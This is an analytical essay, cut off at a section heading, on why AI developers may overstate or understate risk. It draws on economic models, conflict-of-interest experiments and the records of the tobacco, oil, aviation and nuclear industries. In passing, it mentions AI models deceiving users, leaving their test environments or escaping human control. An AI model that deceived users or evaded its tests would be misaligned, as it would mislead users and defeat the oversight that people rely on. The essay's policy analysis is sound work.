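An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is extinction, that view is close to absurd for a person but less so for a shareholder, whose shares could be worthless in both cases if the winner takes the whole market. Commercial incentives could therefore raise enmity above what the people in the company would feel on their own.

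Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so disaster can happen without anyone downplaying the risk. Some executives describe themselves in a similar way. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Musk said in June 2025 that AI was coming whether he took part or not and that he would "rather be a participant". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives four reasons why leaders who acknowledge the danger carry on. They may think that someone else would build the technology anyway, that humanity is better off if their company gets there first, or that their company can handle the safety problem, and they face short-term market incentives. Of these, only the belief that their company can handle the safety problem requires a low estimate of the risk.

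Häggström also describes how distrust of DeepMind contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. In the model's terms, this distrust is enmity, and each new company increased the number of competitors, *n*.

A company racing to develop AI gains if its rivals become more careful and it does not, so it has a reason to warn the industry while reassuring itself. Even honest assessments of its own releases could give a misleading picture of the total risk because, as Häggström points out, a risk that looks tolerable for one model accumulates over many. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after 35 releases across all companies.

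### Who ends up building the models

Even without any pressure to race, the companies that build a dangerous technology are likely to be those that think it is safe. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and five companies estimate it with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. None of them is biased. But the lowest of five such estimates falls, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the truth:

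10% − 1.16 × 5% ≈ 4%

If only the least worried company goes ahead, the public will hear from a developer that sincerely believes the risk is less than half its true size.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies the general problem that when several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overrates it is the most likely to take it. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for society, so self-interest plays no part.

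Their formula for the chance that at least one of *N* people acts, applied to the AI example, gives

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

where *p* is the chance that any one company goes ahead. If each of the five companies builds only when it puts the risk below 5%, then *p* is about 16% and the chance that somebody builds is 58%. The companies that do build put the risk at about 2% on average.

Assuming the companies' errors are independent probably overstates the effect. AI founders have read the same books and often worked for one another, so they will make many of the same mistakes. If half the variance in the five companies' errors is shared, the lowest estimate averages about 6%.

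Companies can also correct for the curse. The winner of an auction should suspect that everyone else saw a reason to bid less, so sensible bidders lower their bids in advance. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that in a simple case with four people, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also objects to the view that the curse affects all agents, however rational. But an AI founder who made this correction might have to give up the company, so commercial incentives could discourage founders from correcting an error that those incentives didn't cause.

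If Anyone Builds It argues that this filter operated on AI founders. In 2015 some people thought that aligning a superintelligence would be as hard as launching a rocket, but "None of them founded OpenAI". Yet Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%, which suggests he does not think the work is safe. The curse can explain this too, because it concerns the net value of acting, and a founder may judge the danger correctly but overestimate how much better the world will be with his own company in the lead.

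Staff selection can bias risk assessments just as strongly. If half of all qualified researchers are very worried about AI, and 20% of the worried ones and 60% of the others would take a job at a frontier developer, only a quarter of the recruits will be very worried.

Those who join AI companies then acquire a financial stake. An employee with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a safety finding takes 10% off the company's value. Experiments in other fields have tested how much such stakes shift people's judgement. Colleagues can also shift a person's judgement, even when no money is involved. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the history of anaesthesia, in which death rates stayed more than a hundred times higher than today's for over two decades. It suggests this happened because anaesthetists compared their record with surgical complications, thought it was good, and got used to it. The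 book argues that AI researchers who trade guesses about the chance of doom at the water cooler have got used to danger in the same way.

### Why silence should be incriminating, and often isn't

A company that has judged a risk correctly must still decide what to publish. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most theories of such decisions assume either that the company can withhold information but not lie, or that it can say whatever it likes. Theories of the first kind predict that the company will reveal everything.

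Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold up to 100 apples and that the seller knows how many are inside. If the label promises "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

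The same reasoning works with several AI developers. Suppose that five models carry risks of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the public knows these figures but not which model each belongs to. If all the developers stay silent, the public assumes 3% for each, so those with 1% and 2% publish their figures. The average among the silent rises to 4%, so the developer with 3% publishes, and then the one with 4%, which leaves only the riskiest model's developer silent and reveals its risk too. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same result for any salesman or regulated firm trying to influence a decision with selected facts, provided that the audience can tell when facts are being withheld.

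Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for unravelling: the market knows that the firm always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. AI developers meet neither condition. Outsiders often cannot distinguish a company that got a bad test result from one that never ran the test, which gives companies a reason not to test. Publishing a result can also reveal trade secrets or show attackers what works.

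Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that a third party can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a company's claim that its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe is more like the doctor's. When buyers cannot check quality, a seller can offer a warranty instead. An AI company could promise to compensate customers for ordinary failures, but its promise to pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe would be worthless because, as in Shavell's argument, it could not afford to pay.

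Even verifiable results can mislead a busy audience. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can absorb only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this by assuming that no missing fact is better than the worst one reported. Someone who reads only the summary of a long system card would have to assume the same about the results it leaves out to avoid being misled.

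Companies with good results may also stay silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns firms that don't know what their audience wants. It cites research showing that the top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene grades. An AI company's audience has conflicting preferences, because a test showing that its model can break into computer systems may alarm a regulator but impress an investor.

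Above all, buyers in Grossman's model penalize sellers who withhold information because the buyers lose out if the apples are not worth the price. A chatbot user bears only a tiny share of any catastrophic risk, so they have little reason to pay more for a product whose maker discloses that risk. Most of the harm would fall on other people, which weakens both the company's incentive to be careful and the customer's incentive to ask about the risk.

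### When unverifiable talk is informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much an expert can credibly tell a decision-maker when their interests differ and nobody can check what the expert says. In the version that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, the expert knows the state of the world and wants a somewhat higher response to it than the decision-maker does. An AI company probably wants weaker rules than the public would choose, so it makes sense to reverse the direction here. Let *t* be the true risk, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants rules of strictness *t*, while the company prefers *t* − *d*.

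Complete honesty can't last in this situation. If the regulator believed every report, the company would understate the risk by *d*, and the regulator would stop believing the reports. In one possible outcome, which economists call babbling, the reports carry no information about the risk and the regulator ignores them.

But if *d* is below ¼, the company can credibly report whether the risk is "low" or "high". The regulator responds to each word with rules suited to the average risk it covers. At the threshold *t*\* between the two words the company must be indifferent, so its preferred strictness lies halfway between the two responses:

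*t*\* − *d* = ½ [*t*\*/2 + (1 + *t*\*)/2]

This gives *t*\* = ½ + 2*d*. If *d* is 0.1, the company says "low" for every risk up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above that. These vague words are credible, though a precise figure from the company would not be. "Low" rules out very little, but "high" is informative because the company would rather not say it. The company can convey more as the two sides' interests converge.

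This is a good reason to take a developer's warnings more seriously than its reassurances. But it depends on an assumption, which the MIT lecturer states openly, that everyone knows which way the adviser leans. If the company might gain from sounding dangerous, "high" loses its special credibility. People who argue over whether AI warnings are marketing are in effect arguing over whether *d* is positive or negative.

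### Reasons to exaggerate

Warning that a model is dangerous can advertise its power more convincingly than calling it the most powerful in the world, because any rival can make the same boast and audiences expect companies to keep quiet about danger. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that in 2015 executives could raise "a few tens of millions of dollars" by calling AI a world-ending issue, from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely than the executives did. This is a guess by people who knew many of those involved, and it doesn't identify any particular deal.

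Using fear to sell AI stops working once enough people see the warnings as advertisements. It also works only with risks that make a model seem capable, such as the risk that it might help to design a pathogen. Warning that a model invents legal precedents just makes it sound broken. A company using this tactic would therefore exaggerate the first kind of risk and play down the second.

Regulation can give a company another motive to overstate risk, because alarmed lawmakers are more likely to pass rules, and the company can profit from a rule that hurts its rivals more. If a licensing rule cost every developer $500 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 1% of it, while a start-up with $1 billion would lose half and might close. The large company would gain overall if the customers it took over brought in more than $500 million a year in profit. A company that has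 fallen behind might prefer a pause, which would give it time to catch up. A rule that large companies support out of self-interest might still protect the public, because in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, fewer teams mean less danger.

The ideal law for a company seeking regulatory capture would make a safety framework it already follows the legal minimum. Such a company would therefore warn loudly about AI in general but resist provisions that forced it to change. An honest company might also resist a provision because it was badly drafted, so supporting a rule that costs a company more than its rivals would be stronger evidence of sincerity than opposing a rule would be of bad faith.

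The motive that Kayser-Bril and Bender describe, drawing attention away from present harms, resembles Milgrom's game with a busy buyer. A legislative committee has time for only a few topics, and a company that can't keep AI off the agenda may still influence which topics fill it. Discussing extinction carries little legal risk, since nobody has suffered it and nobody can sue, but an admission that a chatbot damaged teenagers' mental health could be used against the company in court. The tactic works only if attention to one danger reduces attention to others. If frightening people about extinction makes them more suspicious of AI in general, it will backfire.

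A company can have incentives to exaggerate risk and to downplay it at the same time, and its overall bias would then depend on its audience. It may want investors and recruits to think its technology is momentous, customers to think it is safe, and a regulator considering an expensive rule to think the danger is distant.

### Reasons for candour

Companies also lose money when people catch them hiding things. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) built the standard model of this. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises it as a model in which prices stay above the cost of production and sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $2 billion a year from customers who trust it. If it discounts future profits at 10% a year, their trust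 is worth $20 billion. If hiding a bad test result would save the company $5 billion, and exposure would destroy all of that trust, hiding the result pays only when the chance of exposure is below 25%.

Reputation protects the public less well against catastrophe, because a company may not be exposed until the disaster happens. A race weakens this protection further, because executives who expect one company to win the whole market within a few years have less reason to care about profits in ten years.

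Liability works better for societal risks than for catastrophic ones. A $1 trillion company that has to pay $2 billion for harming its users bears the full cost, so Shavell's limit doesn't apply. A start-up that did the same damage might go bankrupt. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage a company from investigating harm, since its findings may become evidence against it.

Employees are better informed than the public because they can compare what their company says with what is in its files. Skilled researchers can also easily find work elsewhere, so a company that needs people who care about safety has a reason to be honest, at least with them. Over time, this could widen the differences in candour between companies, as candid ones attract worried staff who then insist on candour and secretive ones keep the people who don't mind secrecy.

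Business customers have the most direct influence. A bank that lets a model handle customers' money will suffer if the model leaks data or follows a fraudster's instructions. The bank can demand test results, run its own tests, write a warranty into the contract and switch to a competitor. Grossman's conditions nearly hold here, so developers should disclose a lot. But the bank has no more reason than anyone else to pay for a lower risk of extinction. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* found that developers mostly report faults that testing can reveal. This fits the account above, but developers may report those faults because they are easiest to find.

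### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms could affect the same company at once, but they would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | Likely effect | What people could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to others and limited liability | Too little caution, and understatement to regulators | Companies refuse measures that mostly benefit outsiders, even when their private risk estimates are high. They dispute the risk hardest when the proposed rule is most expensive. |
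| Race | Too little caution, even with accurate beliefs | Companies shorten testing when a rival is about to release a model. They support limits that bind everyone but do not stop alone. |
| Selection of founders | Low risk estimates, or too much faith in their own company | Founders were already more optimistic than equally informed people who chose not to start a company. |
| Selection of staff | Low risk estimates | People who accept jobs are less worried than people who turn them down, and leavers are more worried than those who stay. |
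| Equity and colleagues | Risk estimates that fall over time | Employees become less worried after they join or receive shares, and more worried after they leave or sell. |
| Selective disclosure | Statements milder than beliefs | Auditors and courts find unpublished results that are worse than the published ones. Companies avoid tests that are likely to go badly. |
| Unverifiable talk by a company that wants weak rules | Vague reassurance | Companies use broad categories instead of figures, and their warnings predict trouble better than their reassurances do. |
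| Advertising power | Exaggeration of risks that imply ability | Warnings cluster around launches and fundraising. Private messages are calmer than public ones. |
| Raising rivals' costs and regulatory capture | Exaggeration to lawmakers | Companies support rules they already meet and oppose those that would cost them more than their rivals. |
| Drawing attention from present harms | Exaggeration of catastrophic risk and understatement of societal risk | Companies talk more about catastrophe when present harms reach the news or the courts, and public concern about those harms then falls. |
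| Reputation, liability and business customers | Candour about risks that customers bear or courts can punish | Companies disclose most about data leaks and product failures, and least about catastrophe. |
| Recruitment | Candour towards staff | Companies that compete for safety researchers disclose more, and staff leave when public claims contradict internal evidence. |

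## Experiments on conflicts of interest and the record of other industries

Employees who think their company's technology is safe may have thought so before they applied, or may have come to think so after they joined. Experimenters can separate these two explanations by randomly assigning people to sides. Random assignment also lets them detect bias without knowing the true risk. Spamann (2020) points out in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that if two randomly assigned groups make systematically different predictions about the same event, at least one group must be biased.

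Spamann had 391 law students act out a Supreme Court argument in an insider-trading case, as counsel for the government, counsel for the trader or a justice. Afterwards they predicted who would win. Over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the trader. Most had held their roles for 40 minutes or less, and those who had held them for five days were, if anything, less biased. In two of the classes, half the students first read a reminder that they were now answering as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

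### Taking a side changes private beliefs

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports an experiment in which 98 MBA students negotiated in pairs over a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver after a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they delayed. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by an average of $4,676, and 4% failed to settle.

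*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, which suggests that people become biased while reading the evidence. Some participants learned which side they were on before they read it, and others only afterwards. When participants learned their side first, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. They found an effect in the same direction, but it was so much smaller that their statistical analysis favoured a model with no effect, although they still counted the replication as a success. The evidence for the direction of the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

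Telling negotiators about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues report that those who learned of it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. A training course on motivated reasoning would therefore probably do little for an AI company. Requiring the team that wants to release a model to write out the case against releasing it might help more, and would cost almost nothing.

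The students had little at stake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether professionals are less biased and whether money makes the bias worse. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. These auditors had special reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

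In a second experiment, 112 people in groups of four negotiated the sale of a company, with one agent advising the buyer and another the seller. After giving their advice, the agents privately wrote down their own estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million, so an agent who had knowingly exaggerated for a client should have dropped the exaggeration. But the sellers' agents still put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, the sellers' agents said about $0.9 million and the buyers' agents about $0.1 million, which together explain only an eighth of the gap between the two averages.

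Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations. If this holds for AI companies, a safety researcher paid only a salary could be about as biased as a colleague with $5 million in shares. But the experiment had only 56 agents, split between two sides and three pay schemes, and they were playing for a few dollars. It could easily have missed an effect of pay, and nobody has run it with life-changing sums.

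In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the general process moral seduction and use it to explain why professionals often don't know how compromised they have become. Moral seduction widens *r* − *b*, the gap between the evidence and what insiders believe. It also affects people outside the companies who have taken a side, such as campaigners against AI and researchers at nonprofits founded to prevent catastrophe.

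### Admitting a conflict and removing one

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy in an experiment with 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for being accurate, but only some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others earned more when their estimator guessed high. The detailed figures below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title. The jars held $18.16 on average.

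| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, estimator not told | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, estimator told | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice more extreme. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount the advice, and because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice more after a warning, but not enough, and they made larger errors and earned less money.

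Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. People tend to underestimate jars of coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed them towards the truth. The average estimate in the last row is almost exactly right, even though the individual estimates were the least accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people and the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, avoided this problem. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,394.

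Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Listeners in the AI debate have a harder task than the participants in either group of experiments, because they cannot even agree on whether to adjust the claims they hear about risk up or down.

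Another response to conflicts of interest is to let the people who have them write their own rules, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. Carnegie Mellon University describes research in which doctors and financial planners showed motivated bias when they assessed conflict-of-interest policies for their own professions. Loewenstein, who worked on the research, still wanted professionals to help draft such policies.

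There is stronger evidence for changing who pays the person making the judgement. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably reporting pollution levels they had not measured.

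Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. At about half of them they changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
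- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

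The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered, and Duflo and colleagues argue that each depended on the others. Without checks, even a well-paid auditor can take a bribe, and an auditor who is checked but needs to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency. Six AI companies agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors. If each company picks and pays its own, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

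A regulator could copy parts of the reform directly, for instance by having a second laboratory rerun a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. But nobody can take a second measurement of the chance that a future model escapes human control. The Gujarat regulator also had the power to close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave owners a reason to care what an honest auditor wrote.

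### What happens when companies pay for research

Companies also fund outside scientists, whose findings carry more weight because they seem independent. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Authors with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they were "88 times more likely" to do so, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference look larger than the percentages do. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose who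 had funded them.

Drug trials show a smaller and subtler effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* recounts a review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 studies, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared industry-funded trials with others. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random.

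A company can get favourable results from trials that look sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another dose of the same drug or another of the company's own products. Such a trial may be honest in every detail, but it does not test whether a competitor's drug is better. A company can also benefit from how results are interpreted. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* notes that the 2012 version of the Cochrane review attributed part of the difference to conclusions that the data did not justify.

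The gap between funded and independent research could also have an innocent cause if companies mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. The pattern isn't universal either, since six of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery found no link with positive results. The food industry looks more like the tobacco industry. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice. Among those that tested an intervention, none of the 16 paid for entirely by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

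AI researchers have not produced anything as thorough as the Cochrane review. It relied on thousands of trials with similar methods and declared funding, whereas AI developers test their models in different ways and keep many results private. But some recent work examines which questions researchers choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies had increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. They paid less attention to problems that appear once people use a product, such as bias, and the paper found little research on persuasive or addictive features.

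Food companies have done something similar. *The intersections of industry* describes an analysis in which 40% of the projects they sponsored were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. But Strauss and colleagues' result has a more generous reading. Alignment is the most important problem if the companies' warnings about catastrophe are right, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to pay its staff to look for deceptive behaviour in its own models.

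Selective reporting is easier to document. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let companies publish only the scores they liked. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a rival developer, and the site's operators disputed its findings. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differed only by luck, the best would be about two standard deviations above their average. The same arithmetic applies to safety tests if a company runs many and publishes the most reassuring.

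### Tobacco and oil companies' internal documents

For tobacco and oil, lawsuits and leaks eventually let outsiders compare what companies believed with what they said. In December 1953, soon after researchers produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The following month their companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. It promised to put people's health above every other consideration and said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer.

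Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for the company in early 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories, including the companies' own, and asked people for their views. They reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer, at least as a necessary link in some chain of events. This is close to a direct measurement of *b*. At the time, *b* was near the scientific evidence, and the companies' public statements remained far below it for decades.

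In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive and six other tobacco chief executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public. The companies denied it and appealed, and a higher court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

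ExxonMobil's case allows a more exact comparison because its scientists made numerical forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. They digitised the graphs and compared them with the temperatures that followed, first year by year and then relative to the actual build-up of greenhouse gases. The second method avoided penalising scientists who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel people would burn.

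Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists. Their projections scored an average of 72% on a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. In 2000 the company nevertheless ran a newspaper advertisement about climate research titled "Unsettled Science".

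ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors and praised its staff's diligence. But that case was about how the company accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, not what it had told the public about the science. A stronger point in its favour is that its scientists published many of their findings in journals, so it did not keep the science secret.

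Supran and Oreskes examined that point in 2017, using 187 ExxonMobil documents. They found that 83% of the company's scientists' peer-reviewed papers and 80% of its internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, compared with 12% of its newspaper advertisements on the subject. ExxonMobil objected that they had mixed up two companies, because before the 1999 merger Exxon had done most of the research and Mobil had bought most of the advertisements. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

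So *s*, the risk a company conveys, can depend on its audience. ExxonMobil was frank in technical journals but misled newspaper readers. An AI developer could likewise publish an alarming 200-page system card while its lobbyists tell legislators that the danger is remote. Checking whether the system card is honest would not reveal the discrepancy.

Both records also took decades to become public. The main collections of tobacco documents came out in the 1990s, about 40 years after the meeting at the Plaza, and journalists published Exxon's early climate research in 2015. Outsiders have seen some AI companies' files much sooner. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, which roughly matched his public statements, came out within a decade. One email is a tiny sample, but it differs from the tobacco companies' files, in which private statements repeatedly contradicted public ones.

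### Industries that report their own failures

Tobacco and oil are famous because they were caught, so they may give too gloomy a picture of industry in general. Aviation has a better record, though it improved only after a disaster. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

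The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, therefore took over in 1976. It removes names from the reports and circulates the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days generally escapes a penalty, although accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA has received more than two million reports. The programme reverses the incentives in Grossman's account of disclosure, because the person with bad news gains by reporting it.

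The system works less well for manufacturers. Boeing was competing with Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, and two of its pilots deceived the regulator about software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing admitted this in 2021, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Full disclosure could have led the regulator to demand expensive extra training for pilots. An AI developer deciding what to publish about a new model is in a position closer to Boeing's than to an airline pilot's.

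Nuclear operators also received no clear warning about a near miss at another plant. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, causing the operators to misjudge how much cooling water they had. They recovered. When the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the operators there made the same mistake, which led to a partial meltdown.

The owners of America's nuclear plants realised that an accident at one company's plant could close all the others. By the end of 1979 they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants and reveals the grades at a private meeting of the chief executives. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) reports that executives had ignored confidential criticism but hated to look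 bad in front of their peers, and that insurers began to use the grades in setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, although some of the decline was due to stricter federal regulation.

Peer review among nuclear plants has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, despite years of inspections by both the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the government. Concern for an industry's shared reputation also does little to improve companies' conduct without penalties. American chemical companies adopted a code called Responsible Care after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox (2000) found no sign that its members cleaned up faster than other chemical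 companies. The code had no outside inspections at the time, and the industry did not expel members who ignored it.

AI companies have some of the nuclear operators' reasons to cooperate, since a catastrophe caused by one developer would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But most American nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing each other their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they have more to lose by sharing. They could still copy NASA's programme by having a neutral body collect reports of models deceiving their users or leaving their test environments, remove the company's name and protect those who report promptly.

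### How far the comparison with AI goes

Tobacco companies denied a harm that doctors had already measured, whereas some AI developers warn of harms that have not happened, including human extinction. This difference rules out the simplest analogy, in which AI executives know about a catastrophic risk and deny that it exists. A subtler analogy remains possible, in which executives admit the danger in general but play it down when it concerns their own next product or a particular bill.

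The most persuasive evidence in the Exxon case is also unavailable for AI. Researchers could show that Exxon's scientists were right by comparing their forecasts with the temperatures later recorded. A decade without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI company's internal forecast of one was right, although investigators could still compare the forecast with what the company said in public.

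The analogy works better for societal risks, because people can count the harm and sue over it. Facebook is probably the closest precedent. Its researchers wrote on an internal slide, leaked in 2021, that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 other issues, such as loneliness, most of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped or made no difference. Chatbot makers hold similar data on distressed users and face a similar temptation to keep it private.

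The experiments apply to AI companies more readily than the histories do, because they concern people's judgement rather than any particular product. Spamann's students and Moore and colleagues' agents moved towards whatever belief suited their role, and for some people at an AI company that belief may not be that AI is safe. A low estimate of the danger suits someone hired to sell a chatbot. But the role of someone who joined a company founded to make dangerous technology safe makes most sense if the danger is great and the company is unusually good at handling it. That person might overestimate the risk from AI as a whole and underestimate the risk from their own company's model.

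A developer could test for this at little expense. It could show its safety staff anonymized test results from its own models and a competitor's, ask them to rate how dangerous each model is, and then ask again after revealing which company made each one. If the staff then rated their own company's models as less dangerous and the competitor's as more dangerous, the change would measure their bias.

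## What AI developers say about risk in public and in legal filings

Judging an AI company's candour requires comparing what it tells different audiences. ExxonMobil, for example, was frank with scientists about climate change while it misled newspaper readers. Most AI developers address the public, regulators and other researchers. Since October 2026 Anthropic has also been writing for investors, who can sue if it misleads them.

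### What the largest listed companies acknowledge

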